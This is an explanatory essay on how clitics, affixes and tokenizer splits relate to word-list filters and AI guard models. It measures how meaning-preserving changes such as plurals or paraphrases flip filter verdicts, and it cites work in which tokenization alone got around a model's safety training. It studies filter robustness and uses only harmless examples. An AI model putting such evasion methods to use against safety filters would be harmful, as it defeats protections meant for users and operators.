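# Word boundaries, tokenizer units and the evasion of safety filters: a comparison with clitics

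## The claim and the terms it uses

A content filter is an automatic rule or model that flags or blocks harmful text. Chat platforms run filters on members' messages, and AI providers run them on users' requests and the models' answers. The simplest design is a list of forbidden strings. Suppose the list has one entry, "cat", a harmless stand-in for a word the operator wants to block.

The operator of a filter must first decide what counts as a match. In Discord's *Auto Moderation*, the documentation for the chat platform's built-in filter, a whole-word match requires whitespace on both sides of the keyword. A whole-word rule for "cat" therefore catches "my cat slept" but not "my cats slept", where an "s" follows the keyword instead of a space. A substring rule matches the letters anywhere, so it catches "cats" but also "concatenate". A Discord guide for moderators also lists "scathing" and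 "locate" and urges care. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* recounts such a mistake in a live system. In May 2020, Twitter's pornography filter kept the surname of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, out of the trending topics.

The operator wanted something closer to "the noun *cat*, in whatever form it appears", which neither rule captures. English speakers apply that rule without trying because they know that "cats" is "cat" plus a plural ending and that "concatenate" doesn't contain the noun. The claim at issue is that many filters lack this knowledge and judge text by units whose boundaries don't match those of its meaningful parts, so they miss harmful text that a filter with some knowledge of grammar would catch. Linguists face a version of the same problem with clitics, small attached elements that don't fit simple rules about where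 one word ends and the next begins.

### Pieces of language and pieces of text

A morpheme is the smallest piece of language that carries meaning or grammatical function, such as "book" and "-s" in "books". An affix is a bound morpheme (one that cannot stand alone) that attaches to one class of word, as the plural ending attaches to nouns. The part of a word to which affixes attach is the stem. A clitic is also bound and attaches to a neighbouring word, called its host, but *Types of clitics in the world's languages* distinguishes it from an affix because it is not restricted to one class of word. The English possessive 's, for example, attaches to a noun in "the cat's tail" and to a preposition in "the man I spoke to's cat".

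A whole-word rule treats "cats" and "cat's" the same way, since both have extra characters where the rule needs a space. The difference between a plural ending and a clitic matters when a program tries to remove those characters. Plural endings attach to nouns, so the program can mostly limit its search to nouns, while a clitic can attach to almost any kind of word.

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. A tokenizer, a program with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, turns each string into a sequence of them. It normally produces one sequence for a given string, called the canonical tokenization, although other sequences from the same vocabulary would spell the same string.

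*Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) compares tokens with morphemes by counting the letters at which each ends. The Turkish word "kitaplarımızda", "in our books", consists of kitap (book), lar (plural), ımız (our) and da (in), so its morphemes end after letters 5, 8, 12 and 14. A tokenizer might cut it into kitapl, arımız and da, which end after letters 6, 12 and 14. The match at 14 is left out because the last token and the last morpheme always end where the word does. One of the tokenizer's two inner cuts falls on a morpheme boundary, which gives a precision of 1/2. That cut matches one of the three inner morpheme boundaries, which gives a recall of 1/3. Researchers usually combine the two figures into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.4 here and would be 1 for a perfect match.

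### Filters and their errors

A word-list filter flags text that contains a listed string. A learned classifier is a trained model that scores text for harm, and a guard model is a learned classifier that checks a language model's inputs or outputs. One product may include several kinds of filter. AWS's *Create your guardrail*, which documents filters that Amazon sells with its AI services, lists content filters for categories such as hate and violence alongside word filters that need an exact match. A morpheme-aware filter splits words into stems and attached pieces before deciding whether to flag the text, so given "cats", it would look up "cat".

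A miss is harmful text that a filter passes, and a false alarm is harmless text that it flags. Making a word list longer or a rule looser tends to reduce misses but increase false alarms. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran a word-list filter over English test cases. It flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences written to resemble hate speech and missed 60.7% of hateful ones. When they put very common words back on the list, misses fell to 45.7% and false alarms rose to 70.2%. Experts wrote these cases to be difficult, so the percentages don't show how often the filter would err on everyday traffic.

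The hateful sentences behind those numbers contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults, so better handling of word boundaries would not have helped the filter find them. Filters miss things for many reasons, so a high overall miss rate is weak evidence that boundaries are the cause.

### Invariance

One way to isolate the effect of boundaries is to compare a filter's verdicts on a text before and after a change that preserves its meaning, such as turning a listed noun into its plural. Let f(x) be the filter's verdict on a text x, with 1 for "flag" and 0 for "pass", and let T be a set of such changes. The filter is invariant to T if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every text x and every change t in T.

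When invariance fails, the miss rate is the share of harmful texts flagged before the change that the filter no longer flags after it. If a filter flags 200 harmful texts and passes 30 of them once the nouns are plural, the change causes a miss rate of 15%. The measure excludes harmless texts because a filter that stops flagging them after the change has improved.

"Meaning-preserving" should be read loosely, because "cats" does not mean quite the same as "cat". *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapted invariance tests from software engineering to language processing, asks for changes that are "label-preserving". That reading fits better here, because a filter that ought to flag the singular ought to flag the plural too. Some attached pieces fail this condition. The "n't" in "isn't" can reverse what a sentence asserts, so a filter may be right to change its verdict when it appears. Because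 the test compares two verdicts with each other, nobody has to label the texts first, although a miss rate in the sense above still depends on knowing which texts are harmful.

A filter can be invariant without being accurate. For example, a filter that flags nothing is invariant to every change in its input. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for question answering. It treats giving the same answer to a reworded question as independent of giving the right one.

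*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of the trivial kind of stability. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. When the shared target was the average of the paraphrases' scores, verdicts changed less often, apparently because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell by about 1%. A more cautious target also made verdicts more stable, but it raised accuracy by more than 2%. A miss rate is therefore of little use without a false-alarm rate and an accuracy figure.

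Before that training, Pinneri and Louizos had tested six guard models as released. Among responses that a model had confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the same model scored as safe. Among confidently safe responses, fewer than 1% flipped the other way. Several of the "unsafe" figures are round (50, 60 and 75%), which suggests that they come from small groups of texts, so their exact values deserve little weight. The models' scores clearly can change under paraphrase. But a paraphrase may replace every word in a sentence, so this does not establish that the scores would also change when a plural ending adds one letter.

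### The argument in five premises

With these terms the claim becomes an argument:

1. No simple rule finds words in all languages.
2. Tokens do not reliably match words or morphemes.
3. Some filters decide by words or tokens.
4. Meaning-preserving changes at the boundaries of words and morphemes therefore change those filters' verdicts.
5. A morpheme-aware filter would keep its verdict under the same changes.

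If all five hold, filters of the common kind miss harmful text that a morpheme-aware filter would catch.

Premise 1 has good support in linguistics. Haspelmath, a linguist who reviewed the usual criteria for wordhood, urged great care with general claims that rest on a cross-linguistic "word". Cecchini (2025), in *Quid verbumst?*, notes that even Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating grammar that takes the word as its basic unit, does not spell out how to identify one. But the argument depends on this premise less than its position suggests. A whole-word rule against "cat" would miss "cats" even if linguists settled the definition, since both are words. The difficulty of defining a word rules out one repair, a better word-finding rule that works everywhere.

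Premise 2 needs the word "reliably" because tokens match morpheme boundaries better than chance. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026) tested one common type of tokenizer in 15 languages and found that it did better than random cuts in all of them. The match can still be poor. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), a comparison on about 60,000 Hindi and 42,000 Marathi words, no tokenizer exceeded an F1 of 0.48. That is not far above the invented Turkish example, and the test was lenient because it left out words whose spelling changes where morphemes join. *Morpheus* (2026) tested a byte-level tokenizer on 50 Turkish words, skewed towards unfamiliar ones, and found that it produced the right number of pieces for 48% and exactly the right pieces for 6%.

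Product documentation is enough to support the word half of premise 3. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that allows up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each, all matched exactly. Some filters do decide token by token, but the clearest cases act on training data rather than users' messages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used a classifier to identify individual medical tokens in a model's training text. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a public blocklist of 403 terms yielded only 55 single-token entries for a filter to act on. A term that the tokenizer splits into two or more tokens has no entry of its own in such a filter.

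The "therefore" in premise 4 is doubtful for guard models, which read tokens but don't decide by any single one. It is sound for an exact-match list, where changing the characters next to "cat" makes the match fail. A learned classifier weighs the whole sequence and may well have been trained on thousands of instances of "cats". *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) warns that a small typo can upset how a tokenizer divides a word, but a different division need not change the classifier's verdict. According to *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), modern language models can read sequences other than the canonical tokenization, although their ordinary training never includes them, and they do it less well the more finely the text is divided. The tokenizer still makes a difference. *TokSuite* (2025) compared 14 language models that differed only in their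 tokenizers and found that some handled natural variation in spelling and word form better than others, though none of the 14 was a filter. For learned filters, premise 4 therefore has to be measured and cannot be inferred from premises 2 and 3.

Premise 5 is a prediction, and "cats" is the easy case for it. The filter must recover the stem, which it may fail to do for a noun it has not processed before. It must also avoid flagging words that share the stem but not its meaning. "Catty" divides into "cat" and "-y" but means spiteful, so flagging it for its stem would be a false alarm.

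### Two questions inside "evade"

Text can "evade" a filter in two senses. The first is an unintended miss, as when a person writes "cats" because the sentence is about more than one cat, with no filter in mind, and the text gets through. The second is deliberate evasion, in which a person looks for a form that the filter passes and uses it for that reason. Security specialists reserve the word for this second case. SecurityWeek describes a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, in which evasion attacks involve altering an input to change a system's response.

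Whether ordinary grammar lets harmful text evade filters depends on premises 3 and 4, and on premise 2 if the filter decides by tokens. It also depends on how often harmful text contains the troublesome forms, which none of the premises covers. A gap that affects only a rare ending hardly matters here. Premise 1 is relevant to proposals to close the gap with a better definition of a word, and premise 5 to proposals to close it with morphology.

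Unintended misses are easy to attribute to the wrong cause. In Arabic, the word-list filter that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged only 4.3% of the harmless look-alikes and none of the implicitly hateful sentences. Arabic writes its definite article and some conjunctions joined to the following word, so a filter that compares whole words could be failing at word boundaries. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the result to the list's thin coverage of Arabic, which is at least as plausible. Telling the two causes apart would require pairs of texts that differ only in the attached article or conjunction.

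Deliberate evasion also depends on premises 3 and 4, but it needs only a much weaker form of premise 4, because one change that works is enough, however rare it is in ordinary writing. The relevant measure is the share of flagged texts for which *at least one* t in T makes the filter pass the text. This can be far higher than the rate for any single change. If plurals get 15% of the texts through and possessives get a different 10% through, someone who can try both gets 25% through. Pinneri and Louizos counted flips this way, so their figures overstate how often a single innocent rewording would change a verdict. Deliberate attempts have also succeeded against language models themselves; *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* cites earlier work in which tokenization alone was enough to get around a model's safety training.

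Premise 5 becomes correspondingly harder to satisfy. For ordinary grammar, a morpheme-aware filter only has to handle the endings and clitics that people commonly use. When someone is searching for a gap, the filter has to keep the same verdict whatever change that person makes, including changes that no grammar describes.

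## Clitics, affixes and the definition of a word

A whole-word rule treats whatever stands between two spaces as a word. Premise 1 is that no simple rule, including this one, finds words in all languages. A word could also be defined by sound, for example as a stretch of speech with one main stress, or by grammar, as a piece that the rules for building sentences treat as a whole. In "cats sleep", all three definitions give the same two words. They give different results when a sentence contains clitics or certain affixes.

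### Spelling, sound and grammar

The English possessive 's can attach to a whole phrase. *Types of clitics in the world's languages* gives the example "the lady I met yesterday's offer". The offer belongs to the lady, so 's goes grammatically with all of "the lady I met yesterday". In speech, however, 's is only a consonant at the end of "yesterday", and writers join it to that word too. "Yesterday's" is therefore a unit in sound and spelling but not in the grammar of the sentence.

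The Italian sentences "vuole comprarlo" and "lo vuole comprare" both mean "she wants to buy it", and in both "lo" is the object of "buy". Italians write "lo" as part of the verb in "comprarlo" but as a separate word before "vuole" ("wants"). It has no stress of its own in either position, so counting main stresses gives the same number of words for both sentences, while counting by spaces gives two and three. A rule that matches "comprare" ("to buy") only as a whole word would catch only the second sentence. Haspelmath (2011), in *The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax*, gives a similar Spanish pair, "quiero besarte" and "te quiero besar", which both mean "I want to kiss you".

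Polish has a past-tense marker for "I" that can attach to different words. Speakers can say "when I helped Janek" as "kiedy Jankowi pomogłem", with -em on the verb, as "kiedy Jankowim pomógł", with -m on Janek's name, or as "kiedym Jankowi pomógł", with -m on "when". The marker looks like a separate grammatical unit because it can attach to words other than the verb, but Polish writers always join it to another word.

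Pronunciation gives mixed evidence about whether the Polish ending -em is part of the verb. When -em follows the verb, the verb's own vowel changes from ó (pronounced "oo") to o, an irregular change of the kind linguists expect inside a word. But stress suggests that such endings are separate. Polish normally stresses the second-to-last syllable, but Haspelmath notes in *Defining vs. diagnosing linguistic categories* that conservative speakers stress "widzieliśmy" ("we saw") one syllable earlier, as if the ending -śmy ("we") were not there.

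### "Kitaplar da" and "kitaplarda"

The Turkish expressions "kitaplar da" ("the books too") and "kitaplarda" ("in the books") differ in writing only by a space. Both begin with "kitap" ("book") and the plural ending -lar. Turkish spelling rules require a space before the clitic "da" ("too") and no space before the affix -da ("in"). A filter that matches only the whole word "kitaplar" would therefore catch "kitaplar da" and miss "kitaplarda", although both mention books.

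In their grammar of Turkish, Göksel and Kerslake confirm that "da" is a clitic with an additive meaning. They say that Turkish clitics follow any suffixes on the last word of a phrase and that most can attach to any type of phrase, whereas a suffix is fully integrated with its word. "Da" (or "de", depending on the vowel before it) follows a pronoun in "sen de", "you too", an adjective in "güç de olsa", "even if it is difficult", and a noun that already has two suffixes in "oğluna da", "to his son too". The suffix -da, meaning "in", attaches only to nouns and words that stand in for them, as in "yolda", "on the road".

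Linguists use the term "non-selectivity" for this freedom to attach to many classes of host. A non-selective piece may still be restricted in other ways. The Polish marker for "you" can attach to "what" in "coś tam widziała?", "what did you see there?", but Haspelmath reports that it can't attach to "place" in a question beginning "in which place". The restriction can't apply to nouns in general, because the related marker for "I" can attach to the name Janek.

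The Turkish clitic "da" and affix "-da" differ only partly in sound. Turkish has vowel harmony, so the vowel of an ending adapts to the vowels before it. Both kinds of "da" adapt, as in "evler de" ("the houses too") and "evlerde" ("in the houses"), which suggests that each is part of the word before it. But the affix normally takes the stress, and the clitic can't. Their consonants can also differ, since the affix becomes "-ta" in "kitapta" ("in the book") while the clitic keeps its "d" in "kitap da" ("the book too").

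Spacing in written Turkish does not always follow vowel harmony and stress. The negative "-me" in "gelmedi" ("he didn't come") and the question marker "mi" in "geldi mi?" ("did he come?") both follow vowel harmony and stay unstressed, but writers join the negative to the verb and put a space before the question marker.

Turkish writers sometimes confuse the two kinds of "da", and spelling guides warn them not to join the clitic to its host. If someone writes "kitaplarda" to mean "the books too", the whole-word rule misses it because of the spelling mistake. A program that strips endings would get back to "kitap" whichever "da" the writer meant. But it would have to distinguish these endings from a "da" that is part of the word itself, as in "oda" ("room"). Removing the last two letters there would leave "o" ("he, she or it").

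It would help if every language put a space before clitics and none before affixes, as Turkish does with this pair. All four combinations occur:

| | Space | No space |
|---|---|---|
| Clitic | Turkish "da", "too" | English 's; Basque -a, "the"; Turkish -ken, "while" |
| Affix | German "zu", "to", in "zu gehen", "to go" | Turkish -da, "in"; English plural -s |

The Basque article attaches to the last word of its phrase, which is a noun in "etxea", "the house", and an adjective in "etxe berria", "the new house". Turkish -ken attaches to a verb in "dolaşırken", "while walking", and to a noun in "öğrenciyken", "as a student". German "zu" always comes directly before a verb, which makes it an affix by the test of selectivity, but German writers put a space after it in "zu gehen" and none in "wegzugehen", "to go away". Good and Yu argue that one set of Turkish subject endings consists of suffixes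 and the other of clitics that developed from reduced pronouns, but Turkish writers join both sets to the verb.

### Ten tests for a word

Linguists may not get a consistent answer by asking speakers what the words of their language are. The best evidence comes from people who don't read or write the language, because literate people tend to repeat the spelling rules they learned at school. Haspelmath found only one experiment with such speakers, in which the linguist John Peterson presented 12 sentences in Kharia, a language of India, to six speakers who were literate in Hindi. They disagreed about the number of words in every sentence, and for one sentence their counts ranged from one to four. Six people is a small sample, but disagreement on all 12 sentences is hard to reconcile with a shared, clear intuition.

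Linguists have mostly relied on grammatical tests instead. Haspelmath examines ten of them and asks whether any identifies roughly the units that writers and linguists separate with spaces. He uses that standard because a unit that didn't resemble the familiar word could hardly be called a word.

One test for a word boundary is whether speakers can pause there. English speakers can't pause before 's, which should be a word if clitics are words, and speakers of Dalabon, an Australian language, do pause inside a long verb meaning "he will get firewood". Another test is whether a form can be a complete utterance. The American linguist Leonard Bloomfield defined a word in 1933 as a "minimum free form", one that people can say alone and that doesn't consist entirely of smaller forms they can say alone. By this definition, "firewater" isn't a word, because "fire" and "water" can each stand alone,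 and "to Lagos" is one word, because "to" can't stand alone. Part of Bloomfield's idea still holds, since a form that can be a complete utterance can't be an affix.

Words should also be able to move, while the parts of a word should keep a fixed order. But in Chintang, a language of Nepal, prefixes can come in any order. A more serious problem is that anyone testing for movement has to assume that the same piece appears in both places. Latin "cum", "with", comes before its noun in "cum grano salis", "with a grain of salt", but after the pronoun in "mecum", "with me". Linguists may analyze "cum" as a single word that moves or as a preposition and a suffix that look alike, and the test can't show which analysis is right.

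Interruption is a better test, at least in English. "Never" fits between "he" and "loved", so they are two words. But nothing fits between "both" and "my" in "both my parents", which English speakers count as three words. In Pawnee, a language of North America, the test fails in the opposite way. Speakers can insert "rīks" ("arrow") into "tātukut" ("I have cut it for you") to get "tāturīkskut" ("I have cut your arrow"), which is still a single word in the usual analysis.

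Non-selectivity, which separates clitics from affixes, is also an unreliable test for words. Speakers of Òko, a language of Nigeria, can express "in" with a high tone on the first syllable of a phrase. In "in God's house", the tone falls on "God", though the location is the house. The marker isn't tied to the noun it belongs with, yet a tone is hardly a word. English 's also complicates the test, because the possessive disappears after the plural -s. People say "anyone who likes children's ideas" but "anyone who likes kids' ideas". Linguists associate that kind of merger with affixes, and some class 's as an affix that attaches to the edge of a phrase.

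Three tests concern whether the grammar of a sentence can reach inside a word:

- *Joining with "and".* Parts of words supposedly can't be joined or left out, but English has "pro- and anti-war". In Turkish "kedi ve köpeklerime", "to my cats and dogs", the endings for the plural, "my" and "to" appear only on "dogs" and can apply to both nouns.
- *Reference by a pronoun.* "He took the teapot and poured it into the cup" sounds wrong if "it" means the tea. "McCarthyites are now puzzled by him" is fine, so a pronoun can sometimes refer to part of a word.
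- *Movement to the front of a question.* Nobody asks "which school did you see the bus?" about a school bus. But speakers front whole phrases, and most single words can't move on their own either, so the failure says little about "school bus" being a word.

The remaining two tests concern irregularity. Irregular sound changes should occur only inside words, but the mobile Polish marker changes the verb's vowel. Mismatches between form and meaning, such as one ending carrying two meanings, should also be typical of words, but they occur in phrases too. French "du" combines "of" and "the", and "we have eaten" uses both "have" and the form "eaten" to express the perfect.

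Haspelmath concludes that none of the ten tests is both necessary and sufficient for being a word, and that no combination of them matches the units linguists write as words. Combining tests also lets linguists choose the ones that favour their analysis. The most popular tests each appeared in only six of the nine studies he compared.

This standard is demanding because one counterexample is enough to defeat a definition, whereas a filter could still be useful with a rule that failed once in a thousand words. Haspelmath also leaves open that words might form a recognisable cluster with blurred edges, though in 2011 he knew of no systematic evidence for one. His argument therefore defeats the tests linguists had proposed but still allows for rules that work well within a particular language.

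### Telling clitics from affixes: the case of n't

A different set of tests has become the usual starting point for separating clitics from affixes. Arnold Zwicky and Geoffrey Pullum proposed it in *Cliticization vs. inflection* (1983) and used it to argue that the English n't of "haven't" is an affix. The more obvious analysis, which Zwicky had earlier held, is that n't is a clitic, a shortened "not" that attaches to the verb. The textbook chapter *Guided reading* works through their argument, which is easiest to follow by comparing n't with 've, the short form of "have" that they treat as a clitic.

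- *Choice of host.* Affixes are choosier than clitics. N't attaches only to auxiliary verbs such as "have" and "could", and the full list fits on a page. 've also attaches to pronouns, as in "we've".
- *Gaps.* Affixes are more likely to have unexplained gaps. Zwicky and Pullum didn't have "mayn't" in their own English, although it is easy to pronounce.
- *Irregular form.* "Do" changes its vowel in "don't", and "shall" loses its l in "shan't".
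- *Irregular meaning.* "You mustn't go" means the same as "you must not go". "You can *not* go", with stress on "not", can mean that staying away is an option, and "you can't go" never means that.
- *Sentence rules.* Turning a statement into a question moves n't along with its verb, so "you haven't been there" becomes "haven't you been there?". "You could've been there" doesn't become "could've you been there?".
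- *Stacking.* Clitics can attach to clitics, as in "she'd've", but affixes can't. Nobody says "she'dn't".

N't qualifies as an affix on all six tests. That is a strong result for n't, but the tests describe tendencies, and for three of them Zwicky and Pullum claimed only that a property is "more characteristic" of affixes. The test with questions also relied on a theory in which speakers build words, arrange them into sentences and only then attach clitics. *Guided reading* explains that many linguists have since adopted a theory in which the same rules build both words and sentences. The contrast between "haven't you" and "could've you" remains whichever theory is right.

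A program can separate n't from its host more easily than 's, because it can store every auxiliary that takes n't, including those in "won't" and "shan't". No list could cover every host of 's. English writers use an apostrophe for both affixes and clitics, as in "haven't", "could've" and "the cat's tail", so the contraction rules that some tokenizers apply at apostrophes can't distinguish the two.

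### Definitions by decree

Marusic (2025) explains that a clitic is traditionally defined as a piece that depends on a neighbour for its sound but is independent in syntax and meaning. Holmstedt, in *Clitics*, quotes a similar description by Zwicky from 1994. This definition fits the Turkish "da" well but the Polish "go" ("him") less well. "Go" has a full vowel and could be a word by its sound, but it can't begin the Polish sentence meaning "I saw him yesterday". English -ness poses the opposite problem, because it resembles a clitic in not affecting stress but nobody calls it one. "Grammaticalness" keeps the stress of "grammatical", while "grammaticality" shifts it.

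Adding a category between clitics and affixes doesn't necessarily help. Linguists working on Makassarese, a language of Indonesia, described a type of ending that counts when stress is placed, as an affix does, but attaches to phrases, as a clitic does. Haspelmath points out that the ending meaning "the" doesn't fit this category either, because it counts for stress after a vowel, as in "batúa" ("the stone"), but not after a consonant, as in "kóngkonga" ("the dog").

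At that point he thought no rigorous definition of "clitic" worked across languages. By 2023 he had chosen to stipulate one. *Types of clitics in the world's languages* defines a clitic as "a bound morph that is neither an affix nor a root". A morph is a minimal form, close to a morpheme. According to *Concept*, an entry in the online grammar glossary Grammaticon, a root is a morph that denotes an action, an object or a property and can form part of an utterance without another such morph. An affix is a bound morph that isn't a root and always occurs on roots of one class.

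Under these definitions, neither Turkish "da" is a root, because neither can stand alone and neither denotes an object, action or property. The "da" meaning "in" is an affix because it attaches only to nouns, while the "da" meaning "too" is a clitic because it also attaches to other kinds of word. The definitions also give some less familiar results. English "the" and "and" are clitics, although writers put spaces around both. Italian "lo" is an affix, because in the modern language it always attaches to a verb, even when it attaches to "wants" but is the object of "buy", as in "wants to buy it".

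Haspelmath's definition of "word" builds on these terms. As given in Grammaticon, a word is a morph that can stand alone, a clitic, or a root or compound together with its affixes, including any that it requires. The last condition excludes the Latin "lup-", "wolf", which needs an ending, as in "lupus". This definition makes "kitaplarda" one word and "kitaplar da" two, as Turkish spelling does. "Cats" is one word, but "cat's" in "the cat's tail" is two, as is the Basque "etxea". The first two written words in "lo vuole comprare" count as one.

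This definition solves the problem of consistency by relying on an analysis that somebody has already done. To apply it, a program needs data on which pieces are roots and which classes of root each ending attaches to. A filter with this data would already be largely morpheme-aware. Not all linguists accept the definition, either. Cecchini, who tried applying it to Latin, calls it "not fully uncontroversial".

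Zwicky rejected the approach when he and Haspelmath discussed it on a linguists' mailing list in December 2021. In *odd clitic behaviours*, Zwicky (2021) first restated his long-held view that "clitic" is just an umbrella term for things with no theoretical unity. Haspelmath answered that linguists need clear terms and reproducible methods for testing claims, and that intuitions often rest on traditional stereotypes. When Haspelmath defended his definition as a choice of terminology, Zwicky objected that linguists should discover the concepts first and name them afterwards. He argued that assigning an old term to one concept by decree makes it wrong for all the others, and that he might as well declare that "clitic" means a hoofed mammal. He allowed that a definition could be worth more if other interesting properties followed from it, but noted that Haspelmath hadn't claimed this.

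They disagree more about terminology than about language. Neither treats clitics as a natural kind with a hidden essence, and Haspelmath had written that he knew of no general law like "if X is a clitic, then ...". Zwicky's condition is the important one for a filter. A programmer who learns that a piece is a clitic by the 2023 definition knows that its hosts vary in class, which is useful when searching for stems, but doesn't know whether there will be a space before it, as "da" and 's show.

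Some linguists prefer to distinguish two kinds of word. Grammaticon quotes Aikhenvald and colleagues, who recognise a phonological word by its sound and a grammatical word by morphology and syntax alone. This distinction accounts for "yesterday's", a single phonological word whose last piece belongs grammatically to a longer phrase. But different sound patterns can give different boundaries for the phonological word. The Turkish "da" belongs to the preceding word by vowel harmony but not by stress, and Haspelmath cites work showing no general tendency for such patterns to converge on the same unit. Identifying the grammatical word still requires the tests that gave conflicting results.

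### What premise 1 establishes

Premise 1 is true if "simple rule" means a surface cue that a program can detect in a string without knowing the language. A space is such a cue, but an unreliable one. It separates "lo" from its verb in one Italian sentence but not in another with the same meaning, and Chinese and Japanese writers don't put spaces between words. Apostrophes and stress are no more reliable, and most written text doesn't mark stress.

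Haspelmath has defined the word for all languages by stipulation, so the premise is false if it means that nobody can do so. His definition, however, requires a grammatical analysis of each language. The premise is also compatible with finding words in a single language. For example, a linguist can write rules for Turkish that treat both kinds of "da" correctly nearly all the time, and a program can apply them. But the premise does rule out a filter that an operator could build once, around spaces or another visible mark, and use for every language with the same results.

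How much harmful text such a filter would miss may depend on the language. Dividing words at spaces may work well in a language with few endings and badly in Turkish, where a single verb has over a million forms. The Turkish example also involves a filter that looks for whole words, while many newer filters process tokens, which don't reliably match words or morphemes.

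## How tokenizers split and merge morphemes

Depending on its vocabulary, a tokenizer might turn "cats" into one token, into "cat" and "s", or into "c" and "ats". Premise 2 is that tokens do not reliably match words or morphemes, and the way engineers build tokenizers gives a reason to expect this. A hand-written rule first cuts text into pieces, mostly at spaces and punctuation. An algorithm then learns from a large body of text which strings inside those pieces to include in the vocabulary. The algorithm relies on how often letters occur together, and neither step uses grammar.

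### Cutting at spaces and apostrophes

Engineers call the first step pre-tokenization. It limits the second step, because the learning algorithm can't join letters from two different pieces. Most tokenizers start a new piece at every space, so the Turkish "kitaplar da" ("the books too") always becomes at least two tokens, while "kitaplarda" ("in the books") can be a single one. These tokenizers therefore have the same faults as the whole-word rule. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tests some exceptions, whose tokens can cover several words, such as "by the way".

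OpenAI has published its pre-tokenization patterns, and the software site Glama hosts a copy. Two of them are in wide use. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the documentation for a version of the same software in another programming language, links cl100k_base to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and o200k_base to GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini. Both patterns list the same seven English contractions: 's, 't, 're, 've, 'm, 'll and 'd. In cl100k_base a contraction is a piece of its own. In o200k_base it is an optional ending on a run of letters, so it stays in the same piece as its host. Applying the two patterns by hand gives these pieces:

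| Text | cl100k_base | o200k_base |
|---|---|---|
| cat's | cat + 's | cat's |
| haven't | haven + 't | haven't |
| she'd've | she + 'd + 've | she'd + 've |
| O'Reilly | O + 'Re + illy | O'Re + illy |
| Ankara'da | Ankara + 'd + a | Ankara'd + a |

A piece can contain several tokens. The cl100k_base pattern prevents any token from containing both "cat" and "'s". The o200k_base pattern allows such a token, but the algorithm joins the two only if the combination was frequent enough in the training text. Otherwise, the tokenizer still divides "cat's", though not necessarily at the apostrophe.

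Neither pattern identifies clitics. The cl100k_base pattern cuts "haven't" at the apostrophe, but the affix n't starts one letter earlier. Both patterns ignore case, so they match the "'Re" in "O'Reilly" as the short form of "are" and separate it from "illy". Turkish writers put an apostrophe between a name and its ending, as in "Ankara'da" ("in Ankara"), and both patterns treat the first letter of the affix -da as the English 'd of "she'd".

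The list of contractions in cl100k_base is unnecessary even for contractions, because another rule in the pattern lets a run of letters include one preceding character that isn't a letter, a number or a line break. An apostrophe and a following "s" would therefore form a piece without the list. The list changes the result only when more letters follow the match, as in "O'Reilly" and "Ankara'da", where it does harm. According to Docs.rs, Llama 3 and Mistral use the same pattern as cl100k_base, while DeepSeek V3 uses one without contractions, which leaves "'da" whole.

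Both OpenAI patterns list only the straight apostrophe. If a word processor has inserted a curved one, o200k_base separates "cat" from "’s" and correctly splits "Ankara’da" into "Ankara" and "’da".

The character a tokenizer joins to the start of a run of letters is usually a space. The tokenizer therefore treats "cat" after a space and "cat" at the start of a line as different strings, and may store both. Land and Meister (2026) counted 5,178 words that are a single token in cl100k_base in only one of these forms. For example, "together" is one token after a space but splits into "to" and "gether" without one. The word has the same morphemes in both positions, so at most one of the two divisions can be correct.

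### Byte-pair encoding

OpenAI's tokenizers learn their vocabularies by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to words because translation systems of the time could not handle words missing from their vocabularies. They expected a system could translate many rare words from their parts. Of 100 rare German words they examined, 56 were compounds and 5 consisted of a stem and a transparent affix.

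BPE first splits every word into single letters and adds an end-of-word symbol, written here as "·". It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and counts again. The number of merges is the only setting. Sennrich and colleagues included a small program that runs BPE on four words: "low", which occurs 5 times, "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3).

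At the start, the pairs e+s, s+t and t+· each occur 9 times, in "newest" and "widest". The pair w+e occurs 8 times, and l+o and o+w each occur 7 times. When pairs are tied, the program picks the one it encountered first. The table shows "newest" through eight merges, alongside "lowest", which is not in the training data.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | "newest" | "lowest" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
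| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | l o w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | l o w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | l o w est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | n e w est· | lo w est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | n e w est· | low est· |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne w est· | low est· |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new est· | low est· |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· | low est· |

To tokenize a new word, the program applies the merges in the order they were learned. "Lowest" therefore becomes "low" and "est·", while "newest" becomes a single token in which the same suffix is fused with its stem. Breaking the ties differently would not change this result.

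After seven merges, the tokenizer split "newest" and "widest" exactly where a linguist would. The eighth merge joined "new" and "est·" into one token because they occurred together 6 times, more often than any other remaining pair. After twelve merges, "widest" would also be a single token, and "est·" would be used only in words without a token of their own. Real vocabularies take far more merges. Sennrich and colleagues used up to 89,500, and o200k_base has almost 200,000 entries.

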